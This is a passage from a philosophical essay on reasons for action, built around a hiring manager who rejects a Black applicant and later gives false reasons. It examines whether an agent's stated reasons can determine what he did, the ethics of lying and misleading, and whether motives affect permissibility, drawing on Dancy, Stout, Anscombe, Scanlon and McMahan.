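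Stout replies that a true explanation has to cite truths. He suspects that Dancy's view sounds acceptable only because we confuse two phrases. "His reason for blowing the whistle was that 90 minutes had passed" can mean that the referee took this to be the reason. "The reason why he blew the whistle was that 90 minutes had passed" is plainly false if they hadn't. Hieronymi also rejects explanation by falsehoods, though she sees what attracts Dancy to it. If facts about Erin's psychology explain why she left, the explanation can seem not to need the end of the meeting, which was all she cared about.

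Dancy describes the referee's point of view accurately, but that isn't enough to answer Davidson. The manager could see both the applicant's race and her two years' experience as reasons to reject her, and we would still need to know which of them moved him.

Jennifer Hornsby rejects the third step with what she calls a disjunctive account. An agent who acts because she believes something may know it, in which case she can act because it is so. Otherwise she merely believes it, and only her believing it explains what she does. Hornsby thinks we should not look for an inner reason common to both cases. John Gibbons similarly argues that knowledge is as indispensable as belief and desire in explaining intentional action.

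Stout has two objections to disjunctive accounts. If Sally's belief that a bear is chasing her is her reason for running only when there is no bear, she loses a reason just because she is right. If it is also her reason when there is a bear, she has two justifications for running where one seems enough. Neither objection seems decisive against Hornsby, who can say that in both cases Sally runs because she believes a bear is chasing her, but that the belief does not justify her running in either.

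*Agency and Actions* (Hornsby, 2004) also rejects the picture of inner states making bodies move. Hornsby's example is someone who spoils a show because she wants revenge on the producer. She could drug the principal performer's drink or simply fail to turn up. The same explanation works for both, although in the second case there is no bodily movement for her desire to cause. A manager could likewise reject an applicant by never answering her letter, and it would still make sense to ask why he rejected her.

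Stout himself answered in 2009 that the second step doesn't follow from the first. When there is no bear, Sally has no reason for running and only thinks she has one. There are still reasons *why* she runs, and they show that she is not behaving irrationally. He adds that her reason might have been some actual evidence of a bear, such as a noise in the undergrowth. In 2004 he had worried that it was too uncompromising to deny the mistaken agent any justification, so he gave the referee a flawed way of justifying his whistle.

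The four views explain the referee's whistle as follows.

| View | Whistle at 90 minutes | Whistle at 85 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | His belief that time was up, with a desire to end the match on time | The same |
| Dancy | That 90 minutes had passed | The same, although it is false |
| Hornsby | That 90 minutes had passed, if he knew it | His merely believing it |
| Stout | The fact that 90 minutes had passed | A way of justifying that wrongly assumed it |

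Davidson would take the point about error further. Your stepping on my toes explains my stepping on yours only if I believe you did it, and the belief explains it whether you did or not, so the fact seems to add nothing. In his thesis, Stout answers that this assumes explanations nest like Russian dolls, and that the innermost is the one that would still hold if the facts were different. Two explanations of different kinds could both be complete. This reply blocks the argument but does not show that the fact is more basic than the belief. Stout also has to concede a good deal to the internalist, since the referee blew the whistle at 85 minutes because of an assumption operating in *him*. Even on an externalist theory, we have to find out something about the agent to know why he acted.

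### Mele's Martians

Alfred Mele devised a case in which a man's movements fit his purposes perfectly but don't seem to be his own action. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Free Will and Action Explanation*, a review of a book by Scott Sehon, describes it. Norm intends to climb a ladder to fetch his hat from the roof. Martians read his mind, paralyse him, and use electrical jolts to move his body up the ladder as he intended. If he shows any sign of changing his mind, they will give him back control.

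The case is aimed at Sehon, who thinks that we explain actions by their purposes and that these explanations are not causal. Norm's movements serve a goal he values, so Sehon's theory counts them as an action, while Mele thinks Norm isn't acting at all. Sehon accepts the result. He says that if Norm had been about to shoot someone and the Martians had squeezed his finger, we would hold Norm fully responsible. He also imagines Jane, whose finger is paralysed and whose doctors install devices that detect when she is about to move it and then move it as she planned. Sehon says we would treat these movements like her other actions. The reviewer replies that we would blame Norm for the shooting only if we already thought he had acted, and that when a computer makes someone's hand go up as she intends, it may be the computer, not the person, that raises it.

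The reviewer proposed a second version, in which the Martians start moving Norm before he has any desire to climb. Sehon agrees that Norm is not acting here, because Norm would be baffled to find himself on the ladder and so cannot have had the goal of climbing it. The reviewer points out that people sometimes surprise themselves, as when he finds himself by the stove and only his companion realizes that the smell of cookies drew him there. In a third version, Norm wants to climb but has not yet formed the intention. Sehon seems committed to saying that Norm acts here, but the reviewer doubts that adding a desire could make so much difference when the Martians move him in both versions.

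Stout has a reply that isn't available to Sehon. Stout thinks purposes explain actions through a causal process, so he can ask whose process it was. In a similar case of Audi's, Tom intends to look at his watch to cut short a conversation, and Ann, who likes to think she makes people do what they would have done anyway, presses buttons that make him look. Stout says the movement belongs to Ann's mechanism and so isn't Tom's action. By the same reasoning, climbing the ladder would be the Martians' action.

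This is the right verdict on Norm, but Stout doesn't explain what it takes for an agent to "embody" a mechanism. He calls this a challenge to his theory rather than an objection. The explanation would have to distinguish Jane's case from Norm's. Her implant responds to her plans and has no plans of its own, which may be why it seems to be part of her. The Martians also respond to Norm's plans, but only as long as it suits them.

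### What made the manager reject her?

For an externalist, the claim that the manager rejected the applicant because she lacked experience is true only if the applicant did lack experience. Her inexperience must also count in favour of rejecting her under some way of justifying decisions, and that way of justifying decisions must have operated in the process that led to the rejection.

In the original case, the applicant meets every advertised requirement, so the claim fails. In the version with the three-year minimum, she falls short and this counts against her, but the manager had not looked at her work history when he decided, so the process could not have responded to her shortfall. When bias makes him read five solid years as thin, the claim is false as it stands, because she does not lack experience. But the operative way of justifying relied on the assumption that she did, and her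 race explains how that assumption got there.

We learn this from the order of events and from what the manager had seen. In the version with the three-year minimum, we could not learn it by asking what he would have done otherwise, because he would have rejected her for the shortfall anyway.

An externalist can say that the manager rejected the applicant because she is Black without suggesting that her race did anything to justify the rejection. Stout considers a West Ham football hooligan who attacks a man for supporting Chelsea. The man's allegiance is no reason to attack him, but it is a reason according to the hooligan's own system of justification, and he acts on that system. Similarly, the externalist has to cite the justification the manager acted on, however bad it is, and can't replace it with the best one available.

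Some managers may not know which system they are acting on. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, argues that Stout and Davidson describe different kinds of action, Stout's done without awareness of reasons and Davidson's done because the agent is aware of them. If he is right, the manager who turns against an applicant on seeing her photograph, without noticing why, might fit Stout's model better than Davidson's.

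The manager can't make it true that he rejected her for inexperience by saying so afterwards. Suppose he decides at two o'clock and fills in the form at three. What he writes can't change how much experience she had or the process that led to his decision. It might affect his later decisions, if he starts to apply the standard he has recorded. Suppose instead that he told himself at one o'clock that experience was what mattered, and then decided accordingly. In that case the consideration was operative because it guided him, and it would have been just as operative if he had never put it into words. Stout's theory doesn't support the view that public statements help to constitute an action, so philosophers who hold that view need a separate argument.

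Freitag (2024), in *Reasons and 'because'*, distinguishes using "because" to give one's reason from using it to explain one's behaviour. Suppose Mary says, "I go to London because John is there," then learns that her friend Julie saw Jim and mistook him for John. If Mary was giving her reason, she was expressing an intention and the belief it rests on, and she now gives up the intention and unpacks. If she was only explaining her behaviour, as she might by citing the firing of some neurons, she would keep the intention and look for another explanation.

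This suggests testing the manager by telling him that the applicant has ten years' experience and seeing whether he reconsiders or looks for another objection. The test isn't conclusive, because Freitag assumes that Mary has no other sufficient reason to go, whereas the manager may have another sufficient reason for his decision. But if he keeps the decision and replaces the explanation, the decision did not depend on what he wrote.

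Freitag's evidence doesn't seem to require his conclusion that reasons are beliefs after all. On Stout's account, Mary was going to London because of a way of justifying actions that assumed John was there, and she unpacks because it no longer assumes this.

### The missing premise

It can be tempting to move from the claim that reasons are facts outside the mind to the claim that the reason on the form determines what the manager did. Suppose he has written, truthfully, that the applicant has less experience than the shortlisted candidates. The argument would run:

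1. Reasons for action are facts outside the agent's mind.
2. What an agent did depends partly on the reason he did it for.
3. The manager has stated a fact outside his mind, namely that the applicant has less experience than the shortlisted candidates.
4. So what the manager did depends partly on the reason he stated.

The conclusion follows only if the manager acted on the fact he stated, which is the point in dispute. Freitag identifies a premise of the same form, that Mary's motivating reason is the reason she gives, in an argument that reasons are not mental states. He grants it only on the assumption that she is sincere, since she might be using John as an excuse to meet Joan. That assumption is enough for Freitag, who only wants to know what kind of thing a reason is, but not here, because a manager who rationalizes is sincere and still wrong about his reason.

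Once we add the missing premise, the argument no longer needs the first one. Suppose Davidson is right and reasons are pairs of beliefs and desires. If the manager reports the pair that moved him, what he did depends on the reason he stated, just as it would on Stout's theory, but if he reports a different pair, it doesn't. Externalists and internalists disagree about what kind of thing a reason is, and neither view implies that agents report their real reasons.

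The applicant's file shows how long her career has been, but nobody can use it to establish whether that moved the manager, because that is a fact about how he reached his decision. The argument may seem plausible because "external" suggests something open to public view, and the length of her career is both outside his mind and open to anyone with her file.

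## Can the reason an agent states settle what the agent did?

Several philosophers and sociologists have held views on which what people say about an action might help determine which action it was. If any of these views is right, the manager who writes "not enough experience" both describes the rejection, truly or falsely, and helps make it a rejection for inexperience.

### The answer to "Why?"

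In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) tests whether an action is intentional by asking "Why?", where the answer sought is the agent's reason. Alvarez, in *Agents, Actions and Reasons*, contrasts this with asking for a mental cause. Someone who jumps because a face at the window frightened him can tell us what made him jump, but he did not jump for a reason, as he would have if he were reaching for a book on a shelf. An agent can also refuse the question. If we ask a man sawing wood why he is waking the neighbours, and he truthfully replies that he didn't know he was, he is not waking them intentionally.

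When the agent does answer, he often gives a further description of the same action. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, the man at the pump says first that he is pumping water and then that he is replenishing the house's supply. If we keep asking why, his answers eventually stop describing anything that is happening now and express only the intention with which he acts.

An agent's answers show what he is intentionally doing, and Anscombe also discusses why we suppose that a man is the sole authority on his own intentions. A defender of stated reasons could therefore argue that the manager should have the last word on whether he was keeping up standards or keeping out a Black applicant.

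This argument works only if the manager answers truthfully. If any answer counted, he could make his rejection of a Black applicant unintentional under that description just by claiming that he hadn't known she was Black. Ozaltun (2016) defends a reading of Anscombe on which the agent's special knowledge of her action is knowledge of what happens, not just of what she intends or is trying to do. Since nobody can know something that isn't so, a manager who says that he is keeping the team experienced when he is keeping it white is not expressing knowledge of what he is doing, and his answer has no special authority.

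### Ascriptions and accounts

Perhaps what someone did depends on how other people treat it. In a 1949 essay, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart claimed that someone who says "He hit her" is primarily ascribing responsibility for the blow, as a court does in a verdict, rather than describing what happened. Hart also thought that such ascriptions are defeasible, meaning they stand unless someone establishes an excuse or another exception. Loui (1995), in *Hart's Critics on Defeasible Concepts and Ascriptivism*, notes that even Hart's critics have found this part of the essay agreeable. If what the manager did depends on such a verdict, his explanation might help to decide it.

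Geach (1960), in *Ascriptivism*, objected that we attribute hundreds of everyday acts to people without blaming or excusing anyone. He added that blame is separate from whether an act was voluntary, even in communities that punish accidents. In his story, a man falls out of a coconut palm and breaks a bystander's neck, and the dead man's brother demands blood for blood. The chief invites the brother to climb the tree and fall on the culprit, but the brother declines. He may still think the culprit deserves to die, but he evidently knows the difference between falling on someone by accident and doing it on purpose.

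Geach's main argument is about logic. We can apply it to the manager:

1. If the manager rejected her because of her race, the firm owes her an apology.
2. The manager rejected her because of her race.
3. So the firm owes her an apology.

Someone who asserts only the first line has not held the manager responsible for anything. But the argument is valid, so the words about the manager must mean the same in the first and second lines. Their meaning therefore can't consist in holding him responsible. Geach concluded that when we ascribe an act to someone, we describe how the act was caused.

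Hart accepted the criticism and disowned his essay. In *Geach and Ascriptivism*, Duarte d'Almeida (2016) argues that Hart was wrong to do so. He takes theories like Hart's to be about what a speaker does in uttering such a sentence on its own, outside an "if" clause, and he thinks Geach's point does not refute Hart's claim. Even if Duarte d'Almeida is right, Hart's theory does little to help the manager, because other people ascribe the action to him, and they can listen to his explanation and reject it.

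The sociologist C. Wright Mills argued in *Situated Actions and Vocabularies of Motive* (1940) that motives are words people offer when someone questions what they are doing. A motive is adequate if it satisfies the questioner, and each kind of situation has its own vocabulary of acceptable motives. We learn these vocabularies as children, when adults attribute motives to us. For example, a mother who tells her child not to be greedy teaches the child both a rule and a motive.

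Mills thought these words could affect what people do. People often ask themselves how they could explain an action before they take it, and they may give up the plan if they have no acceptable answer. Someone can also begin an action for one motive and adopt another halfway through, and the new motive may strengthen his resolve or win him allies. A person who plays a role for long enough, and gives the motives that go with it, may become what he at first only wanted to appear to be.

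Mills was suspicious of the search for "real" motives behind mere rationalizations. He thought an investigator could at most find more words, spoken or half-formed, that had guided the person at the time. This seems wrong about the manager, because an audit with paired files could show that race affects his decisions without uncovering any words. If words did guide him on Tuesday, they were not the ones on the form. In *Reexamining Mills on Motive*, Campbell (1991) blames sociology's neglect of motives on a shift of interest from what an action means to the agent to how people talk about motives. He adds that Mills was mainly interested in vocabularies, and that nobody had yet carried out the research Mills proposed.

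Scott and Lyman (1968), in *Accounts*, studied the statements people make to explain conduct that others find unexpected or improper. They called these statements "accounts" and divided them into justifications and excuses. A soldier who admits killing but says the enemy deserved it is offering a justification. If he admits that killing is wrong but says he was following orders, he is offering an excuse. When others accept, or "honour", an account, the relationship recovers.

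Whether listeners accept a stated reason depends on who they are. In Scott and Lyman's examples, a drug user may be able to justify himself among bohemians but not in court, and a man can tell his wife, but not his boss, that he is depressed because his team lost. "Family problems" can explain why someone is drinking, why he is miserable and why he hasn't married. He may not believe the explanation, but it ends the questions because everybody knows that families cause problems. Citing an organization's rules can end questions in the same way, since everybody knows that people follow rules.

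The agent doesn't always come up with the account himself. *Cooperative Accounts*, a study that builds on this work, argues that people often negotiate an account together, or supply one to the offender, to avoid conflict. A colleague who dislikes arguments might say to the manager, "I suppose she wasn't experienced enough?" and the manager might only have to nod.

These studies explain why people give the accounts they do and what they gain by it. They do not show that an account others accept is true, or that it tells us what the person did. Someone who cites "family problems" when the real trouble is gambling restores the peace just as well as someone telling the truth.

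In *Social Anatomy of Action*, Katarzyna Paprzycka (1997) holds that something a person does is an action if it is reasonable to expect it of her under some description, whether or not she intended it under any. She also thinks that we sometimes act on other people's expectations rather than on our own intentions and desires. This makes action more social than it is for Davidson, but the agent's explanation still doesn't determine what she did. Paprzycka distinguishes acting for a reason from merely having one by treating reasons as criteria of selection instead of causes. If we apply this to the manager, his criterion for selecting among the applicants was race, even though he wrote down experience.

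In *Hegel's Practical Philosophy* (2008), Robert Pippin reads Hegel as holding a related view, that an intention is not something private and complete that an agent consults before acting. On this reading, an agent's own account of what he is doing is provisional. He and others find out what he was really committed to from what he does and how it holds up in a shared social world. The reason a manager writes on his form would therefore not settle what he did. If he says that he cares about experience but keeps interviewing inexperienced white applicants, Pippin's Hegel would take the interviews as showing what his intention was.

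### Giving a reason as taking on a commitment

Other philosophers think that people who state their reasons are often not reporting on themselves. Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) distinguishes avowing an attitude from reporting it. For example, a patient might accept her therapist's evidence that she believes her brother betrayed her. She can report this belief as she would report a stranger's, even if she sees nothing in her brother's conduct that amounts to betrayal. She avows the belief only if she reaches it by considering what her brother did. Similarly, someone who avows a reason takes a stand on what counts in favour of the action, and others can ask him to defend that stand.

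Victoria McGeer argues that we have authority about our own minds partly because we can live up to what we say. If I tell you that I want to learn Spanish, you can expect me to take lessons, and you can complain if I don't. I can live up to my claim by taking them. David Velleman adds that people want to understand their own behaviour, which gives them a motive to do what they said they would, because then their actions make sense to them.

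Suppose that two days after rejecting the applicant, the manager receives an application from a white man with the same amount of experience. The manager has already recorded that this much experience is not enough. A colleague can hold him to that, or he may hold himself to it. If he then rejects the white man for inexperience, that is his actual reason for the second decision, partly because he gave it as his reason for the first.

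It was still not his reason for the first. The manager can decide whether inexperience is a good ground for turning someone away by thinking about the job, as Moran describes. But to tell the applicant whether it *was* his ground for turning her away, he has to know what happened on Tuesday, and experiments suggest that people can be sincerely wrong about why they acted.

### Acts with a recorded ground

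Defenders of stated reasons can find better examples in institutions. Suppose an employment contract entitles an employee to severance pay unless her employer's dismissal letter gives misconduct as the ground. If he writes "misconduct", he withholds the money and gives her a right to a disciplinary appeal, whereas if he writes "redundancy", he owes her the money and she has nothing to appeal against. His thoughts about her misconduct don't determine which of these he does, because the rules go by what he writes.

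By convention, writing the word counts as dismissing her for misconduct, much as a conductor's outstretched arm counts as a signal. Goldman calls this conventional generation. Public bodies also work partly this way, and American courts generally judge an agency's order by the grounds the agency recorded for it.

The recorded ground helps determine what kind of act the employer performed under the contract. Suppose he wanted to be rid of a union organizer, discovered that she had taken some stationery home, and wrote "theft" in the dismissal letter. Under the contract, he dismissed her for misconduct, and that classification determines which procedure and payments apply. But he also dismissed her because of her union work, since that is what led him to act, and what he wrote in the letter does not change this.

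This argument also depends on a rule that gives the stated ground legal or official effect. The hiring manager's form may have no such rule behind it, and then the applicant loses the same job whatever the manager writes. But if the firm let people rejected for inexperience reapply after a year and permanently barred people rejected for dishonesty, the manager would bar her as well as reject her by writing "dishonest".

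### One rejection, three explanations

On Tuesday, the manager rejects the applicant because she is Black. On Wednesday he tells her that she does not have enough experience. On Thursday he tells the board that she wanted too much money, and on Saturday he tells a friend that she wouldn't have got on with the team.

If each stated reason makes for a separate act, a manager who gives three different reasons for rejecting a job applicant has rejected her three times. But he made one decision about one job, and she lost it once. The view also implies that he would reject her again each time he thought of a new reason to give, even if he had forgotten her name by then. Goldman's fine-grained theory doesn't help, although it often counts several acts where other theories count one. On that theory, the manager performs the act of rejecting her for inexperience only if he exemplifies that property,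 which requires that he did reject her for inexperience, not just that he said so.

Perhaps the rejection was a single act that belongs to three types. That would be consistent if the manager had claimed that each reason was one of several. But suppose he tells the applicant that inexperience was the only reason, and tells the board that money was the only reason. Both claims can't be true of the same rejection.

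A defender could say that the rejection was for inexperience *relative to the applicant* and over pay *relative to the board*. This avoids the contradiction, but it makes ordinary disagreement impossible. Suppose the applicant and a board member meet and compare what they heard. They would conclude that the manager had lied to at least one of them and want to know why he had really rejected her. On the relativized view, each already has the whole truth about the rejection as it concerns them, so they have nothing to disagree about.

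Timing is also a problem for the view that the stated reason settles what the manager did. If he had died on Tuesday evening, he would never have given anyone a reason, but he would still have rejected her because she was Black.

Later events can sometimes change how we may describe an earlier one. Once Jones died in July, we could describe Smith's shooting of him in January as a killing, because "kill" implies a death. The manager's words on Wednesday also make a new description of Tuesday's rejection true, since it is now the one that he explained by citing inexperience, but this only describes what happened afterwards. His words cannot make it true that he rejected her because she lacked experience. That would require her lack of experience, or at least his belief in it, to have contributed to his decision on Tuesday.

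To consider Mills's point about adopting a second motive halfway through, suppose the firm really does require three years' experience and the applicant has two. The manager puts her file on the reject pile on Tuesday because she is Black, but the letters don't go out until Friday. On Thursday he reads her work history, notices the shortfall, and decides he would have to reject her anyway. If that judgment helps keep her file on the pile, her inexperience is part of his reason for sending the letter. His reason has changed during a longer action because the shortfall began to affect what he did. It would have changed in the same way if he had kept quiet about the shortfall.

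Defenders might reply that an explanation counts only if other people accept it. In the example, the applicant, the board and the friend all believe what the manager tells them, so all three accounts of the rejection would count. We could give priority to the official record, but then we would be relying on a rule about records, and would need to ask what that rule decides.

It is also hard to see why acceptance should matter this way. The applicant accepts the manager's explanation partly because she can't see the other files. If her acceptance settled what he did, a convincing liar who alone controls the evidence could determine what he had done more easily than a clumsy one. And people usually accept a reason because they think it is the reason the agent acted on. When the applicant learns the truth, she will say that the rejection was racial discrimination all along and that he hid it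 from her, not that it used to be for inexperience and has now become discrimination.

A more modest reply is that stating a reason commits the speaker from then on but doesn't change what he has already done. This seems right. The manager has committed himself to standards of experience, pay and temperament, and other people can hold him to them. If the applicant returns with more experience and asks for less money, he will have to hire her or give yet another excuse. But accepting this reply means giving up the claim that the reason he stated on Wednesday determines what he did on Tuesday.

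Stated reasons are still useful. They are often our best first evidence of why people acted. Needing an acceptable reason to give can stop someone from acting or change how they act, and a reason they give now may become one they act on later. When an institution's rules attach consequences to the recorded reason, the record helps determine which institutional act took place.

### The statement as a second act

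A simpler description of the three-audiences case is that the manager made one rejection and three statements about it. Mills himself suggests this when he says that giving a motive is often a new act, so an apparent discrepancy between an act and the agent's words may just be two acts, one of them verbal.

Each of the manager's statements has its own time, audience and reason. He rejected the applicant because she is Black, and he told her that she lacked experience so that she wouldn't complain. We can judge the statement by asking whether it was true, whether he believed it, and what the listener needed it for. We can answer these questions without first settling how to count actions.

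Each act can also be wrong without the other. If the manager had told the applicant, "We don't hire Black people", he would have discriminated against her without deceiving her. If he had fairly rejected her because she performed badly in an interview but, to spare her feelings, told her that the position had been withdrawn, he would have deceived her without discriminating. Someone who judged each rejection by whether the explanation was honest would wrongly approve of the discriminatory rejection and condemn the fair one.

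Sometimes the same words both perform an act and explain it, as when the employer's letter dismisses the union organizer for theft. A coarse-grained theorist would say that he performed one action in sending it, which was both a dismissal and a statement. We can still ask separately whether he should have dismissed her and whether he told her the truth about why.

### Lying and misleading

The manager's statement to the applicant can deceive her even if it contains nothing false. Roughly, a person lies if he asserts something he believes is false. He misleads without lying if he says something he believes is true to get the listener to draw a false conclusion.

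In the version where everyone on the shortlist has more experience than the applicant, the manager misleads her without lying if he tells her only that. If he says, "I rejected you *because* the people on the shortlist have more experience", he is lying, because he is also claiming, falsely, that he acted on that fact.

A form can make the difference hard to see. If the manager writes "less experience than shortlisted candidates" in a box headed "Background", he has stated a fact, but if the box is headed "Reason for rejection", he has arguably said why he rejected her, and the same words are then a lie.

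In *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), Jennifer Saul argues that choosing to mislead rather than lie generally makes no moral difference to the act, though the choice may reveal something about the speaker's character. Many people think lying is worse, because a listener who is only misled has drawn the false conclusion herself. The applicant's position supports Saul's view. Whichever sentence the manager uses, the applicant believes the same thing for much the same reason, namely that he was in a position to know and she trusted him to be open about it. If he chose the careful wording so that he could deny having lied, he planned the deception at least as thoroughly as a liar would.

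A manager who sincerely rationalizes his decision still misinforms the applicant. He can be at fault for this if, for example, he had reason to doubt his own impartiality but explained the decision without checking.

### What a false reason takes away

A person who receives a reason for a decision can dispute the facts, or accept them and argue that they don't justify the decision. If the reason is sound, she may be able to change whatever counted against her. She can also compare her case with other people's and decide whether an appeal is worth the trouble.

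To do any of this effectively, the applicant needs to know what the decision was based on. If the manager tells her that she lacks experience, she may collect references to prove she has five years of it. If she does, he can object to her salary or her temperament instead, because his decision never depended on her experience. Or she may believe him and spend a year in a job she didn't want to gain more experience. Meanwhile, she has no particular reason to ask how he treated white applicants with the same record.

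A false reason can therefore be worse for her than no reason. If the manager had said nothing, she would have known she was missing the reason and might have asked for it. A true reason that he did not act on can be worse still. If the firm has a three-year minimum and she has two years' experience, she can check the reason, find it correct, and conclude that she has no complaint.

The other listeners lose something different. The board wanted to know whether the manager was hiring well, and his story about her salary gives the board no reason to look at how he treats Black applicants. The friend has less at stake, though he might think differently of the manager if he knew the real reason.

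### Must public reasons be sincere?

Political philosophers have asked a similar question about officials and citizens who justify laws to one another. Micah Schwartzman, in "The Sincerity of Public Reason" (2011), argues that they should offer only reasons they believe are sufficient. He starts from the value of public deliberation, which gives people a chance to test their justifications. If officials state the reasons they find convincing, critics can examine those reasons and may expose a mistake. But critics could refute every insincere reason and still leave the officials' actual grounds for the decision unexamined.

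One can object that a good argument is just as good when someone offers it insincerely. If a tax on sugary drinks will reduce child obesity, Parliament can examine the evidence without knowing whether the Chancellor believes it. Jon Elster adds that insincerity can have good effects, which he calls "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". A politician who wants to help her friends has to propose something she can defend as in the public interest. She may have to change the proposal to make the defence plausible, and she will be embarrassed to drop the principle she appealed to as soon as it stops suiting her. This resembles Mills's observation that people adjust their plans to what they can justify.

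Sincerity is also hard to check, and a committee may not have a single reason for what it does. Five members can each support the same policy for a different reason, and the statement they agree on may not fully express any member's view.

These objections are strongest when the audience can assess the argument for itself. Parliament can commission its own study of obesity, but the applicant can't inspect the shortlist, so she depends on the manager's word for both the facts and his reasons. Elster's civilizing force is also weak in her case, because a manager can cite experience after almost any rejection without having to change the decision.

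Schwartzman's requirement is also limited because it concerns whether the speaker believes the reason she gives is sufficient, and she can believe this without having acted on that reason. The corrupt Chancellor might be convinced that reducing obesity justifies the tax and still propose it only to enrich her husband. Robert Audi has defended a stricter principle, under which citizens who support coercive laws must have an adequate secular reason that is also enough to motivate them. The Chancellor could meet Schwartzman's requirement, but she would fail a test like Audi's because of her motive.

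Schwartzman's requirement may be enough for a legislator asking others to vote for a tax, since they mainly need to know whether the tax is justified. It is not enough for the manager, because the applicant asked why he rejected her. In the version with the three-year minimum, he may sincerely believe that two years' experience is sufficient reason to reject her, and he can say so without violating the requirement. But if he answers "because you have two years' experience", he tells her something false about what he did.

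## Does the actual reason change whether the action was permissible?

Philosophers disagree about whether the actual reason for an act can affect whether it is permissible. An act is permissible if someone may do it, however much blame he deserves for doing it. In the version of the hiring case with the three-year minimum, the applicant has two years' experience, so a fair-minded manager would also have rejected her. The manager who rejected her for her race may have done something permissible for a terrible reason, or his reason may have made the rejection impermissible.

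### "May I do this?"

John Stuart Mill thought that someone who saves a person from drowning does what is right, whether from duty or in the hope of payment. He thought the motive matters only in judging the rescuer's worth. In *Consequentialism, Moral Motivation and the Deontic Relevance of Motives*, Sverdlik finds much the same view in the leading consequentialists from Jeremy Bentham to G. E. Moore, who judged acts by their results. Bentham stressed that a prosecution can do good even if someone starts it out of revenge.

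Ross was not a consequentialist, but he agreed about the swimmer who rescues a child only for a reward, and Audi also separates obligation from motive. Ross argued that we can't be obliged to act from a motive we can't choose at will. A swimmer who feels nothing for the child can still choose to swim, but he couldn't fulfill a duty to rescue the child out of concern. This argument counts against duties to act from a good motive, but it leaves open whether we have duties not to act on a bad one, since people can often refuse to act on a motive they can't get rid of.

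Judith Jarvis Thomson gives an argument that doesn't depend on control. A dying patient in great pain asks for the only drug that will relieve it, knowing that the drug will also kill him. Thomson thinks it absurd that whether the doctor may give it should depend on whether she intends his death or only foresees it. In Thomson's view, even a doctor who dislikes the patient and relishes the thought of his death may give him the drug. T. M. Scanlon adds, in his half of *Intention and Permissibility* (Scanlon and Dancy), that the patient should not have to wait for a doctor with better intentions to come on duty.

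Scanlon also tries to explain why people are tempted to disagree. We can use a moral principle to decide what to do, or to criticise how someone else decided. Suppose I break a promise to make money. Looking back, you could fairly criticise me for treating my own profit as a good enough reason. But if I had asked you beforehand why I shouldn't take the money, you would have told me that I had promised, not that I would be acting for profit. My action was wrong because I had promised, but my motive shows what was wrong with my reasoning.

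Scanlon allows that intentions can matter indirectly. If I tell a friend my strategy for winning an election, and she secretly plans to run for the same post, it is wrong for her to let me go on. Her plan matters because I am confiding in her on a false assumption. *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility* (Lillehammer 2010) describes another indirect role from Scanlon's later book *Moral Dimensions*. If I break a promise to hurt you, my intention is evidence that I may hurt you again. In both cases something more basic than the intention explains why the action is wrong, namely deception in the first and likely harm in the second.

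### The two bombers

The doctrine of double effect gives intentions a more direct role by separating the harms people aim at from those they only foresee. It rules out aiming at a serious harm, even as a means to a good end, and permits a harmful side effect only if the harm is unavoidable and proportionate.

*Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (McMahan 2009) describes two pilots who fight on the just side of a war. Each bombs a military facility, destroying it and the children's hospital next to it. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility and foresees that the children will die. The terror bomber wants to kill the children to frighten the enemy into surrendering, and he bombs the facility only because the explosion will be large enough to kill them. The pilots make the same movements, with the same results. According to the doctrine of double effect, the tactical bomber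 may be acting permissibly, but the terror bomber is not.

Thomson imagines one of the pilots asking us beforehand whether he may drop the bombs. She thinks he should look at the facility, the hospital and the war, and that it would be very strange to tell him to examine his own intentions instead.

Scanlon thinks he can explain what is wrong with terror bombing without mentioning intentions. The rules of war allow an attack that will kill civilians only if it has a military objective, the attackers take enough care, and the deaths are proportionate to the objective. An attack on a residential district has no military objective, so it is wrong whatever the pilots intend. But an attack on a munitions plant is permissible if it meets those conditions, even if the deaths will also demoralize the enemy. This implies that both of McMahan's pilots act permissibly, although one of them is a much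 worse person.

McMahan replies that Thomson has misdescribed the conversation. A pilot who sincerely wants to know what he may do usually hasn't settled on an intention yet, so he has none to examine. If the terror bomber has already made his plan, he can sensibly ask whether he may drop the bombs *in order to kill the children*, and we can tell him no.

Frances Kamm has a different objection to the doctrine. The children will die whichever pilot comes, and she doesn't think they have a right that he act for a good reason. McMahan answers with a case about killing. An enemy is about to murder an innocent man. You could save him only by firing a gun whose recoil would break several of your bones, an injury serious enough that you may let him die. But you would like surgeons to have his organs, and the murderer might damage them, so you shoot the man yourself, even though the recoil breaks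 your bones. He would have died at the same moment anyway, yet it seems that you may not kill him. Kamm and Thomson both think that killing is often worse than letting die, so they already accept that an act can be wrong because of how the agent is involved, even if the victim is no worse off. This is a good reply to Kamm, but it only removes an objection, and we still need a reason to think that intentions matter.

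Ralph Wedgwood defends a more modest version of the doctrine, on which there is normally a stronger reason against an act if its bad effect is intended. A defender of this version need not say that intention settles every case, since it is one consideration among others. Any version still faces the closeness problem. In Jonathan Bennett's form of it, the terror bomber says he doesn't intend anyone to die. He needs the enemy only to believe that the children are dead until the war is over, and he would be delighted if they then turned out to be alive. If we accept this, anyone can escape the doctrine by describing his plan narrowly enough. Defenders therefore need a test of what someone intends that doesn't depend on how he chooses to describe his plan.

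Intuitions about closely matched cases also differ. Moschella, who defends the doctrine, reports that Uwe Steinhoff sees no difference in permissibility between cases that differ only in the agent's intention. On the other side, Liao (2012) argues in *Intentions and Moral Permissibility* that the cases Thomson, Kamm and Scanlon use to argue against the relevance of intention contain confounding factors of their own.

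### Can we choose our reasons?

Scanlon has his own version of the argument from control. He argues that permissibility applies only to options an agent can choose between, and that we can't choose what to see as a reason. In his example, a woman hates a man who is in danger of dying, but she saves him because his death would enrich his heir, her political opponent. She can't choose to save him for a better reason, so her only options are to save him for the reason she has or not to save him, and it would be absurd to say that she may not save him.

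McMahan agrees that she may save him, but his explanation is that there is nothing wrong with wanting to limit an opponent's campaign funds. Someone who thinks intentions affect permissibility only has to say that we may not act for *wrongful* reasons, not that we must act for the best ones. The same reply works for the swimmer, because wanting a reward isn't wrongful either. The rescue for reward therefore shows that an act can be right without a noble motive, which leaves open whether some motives could make an act wrong.

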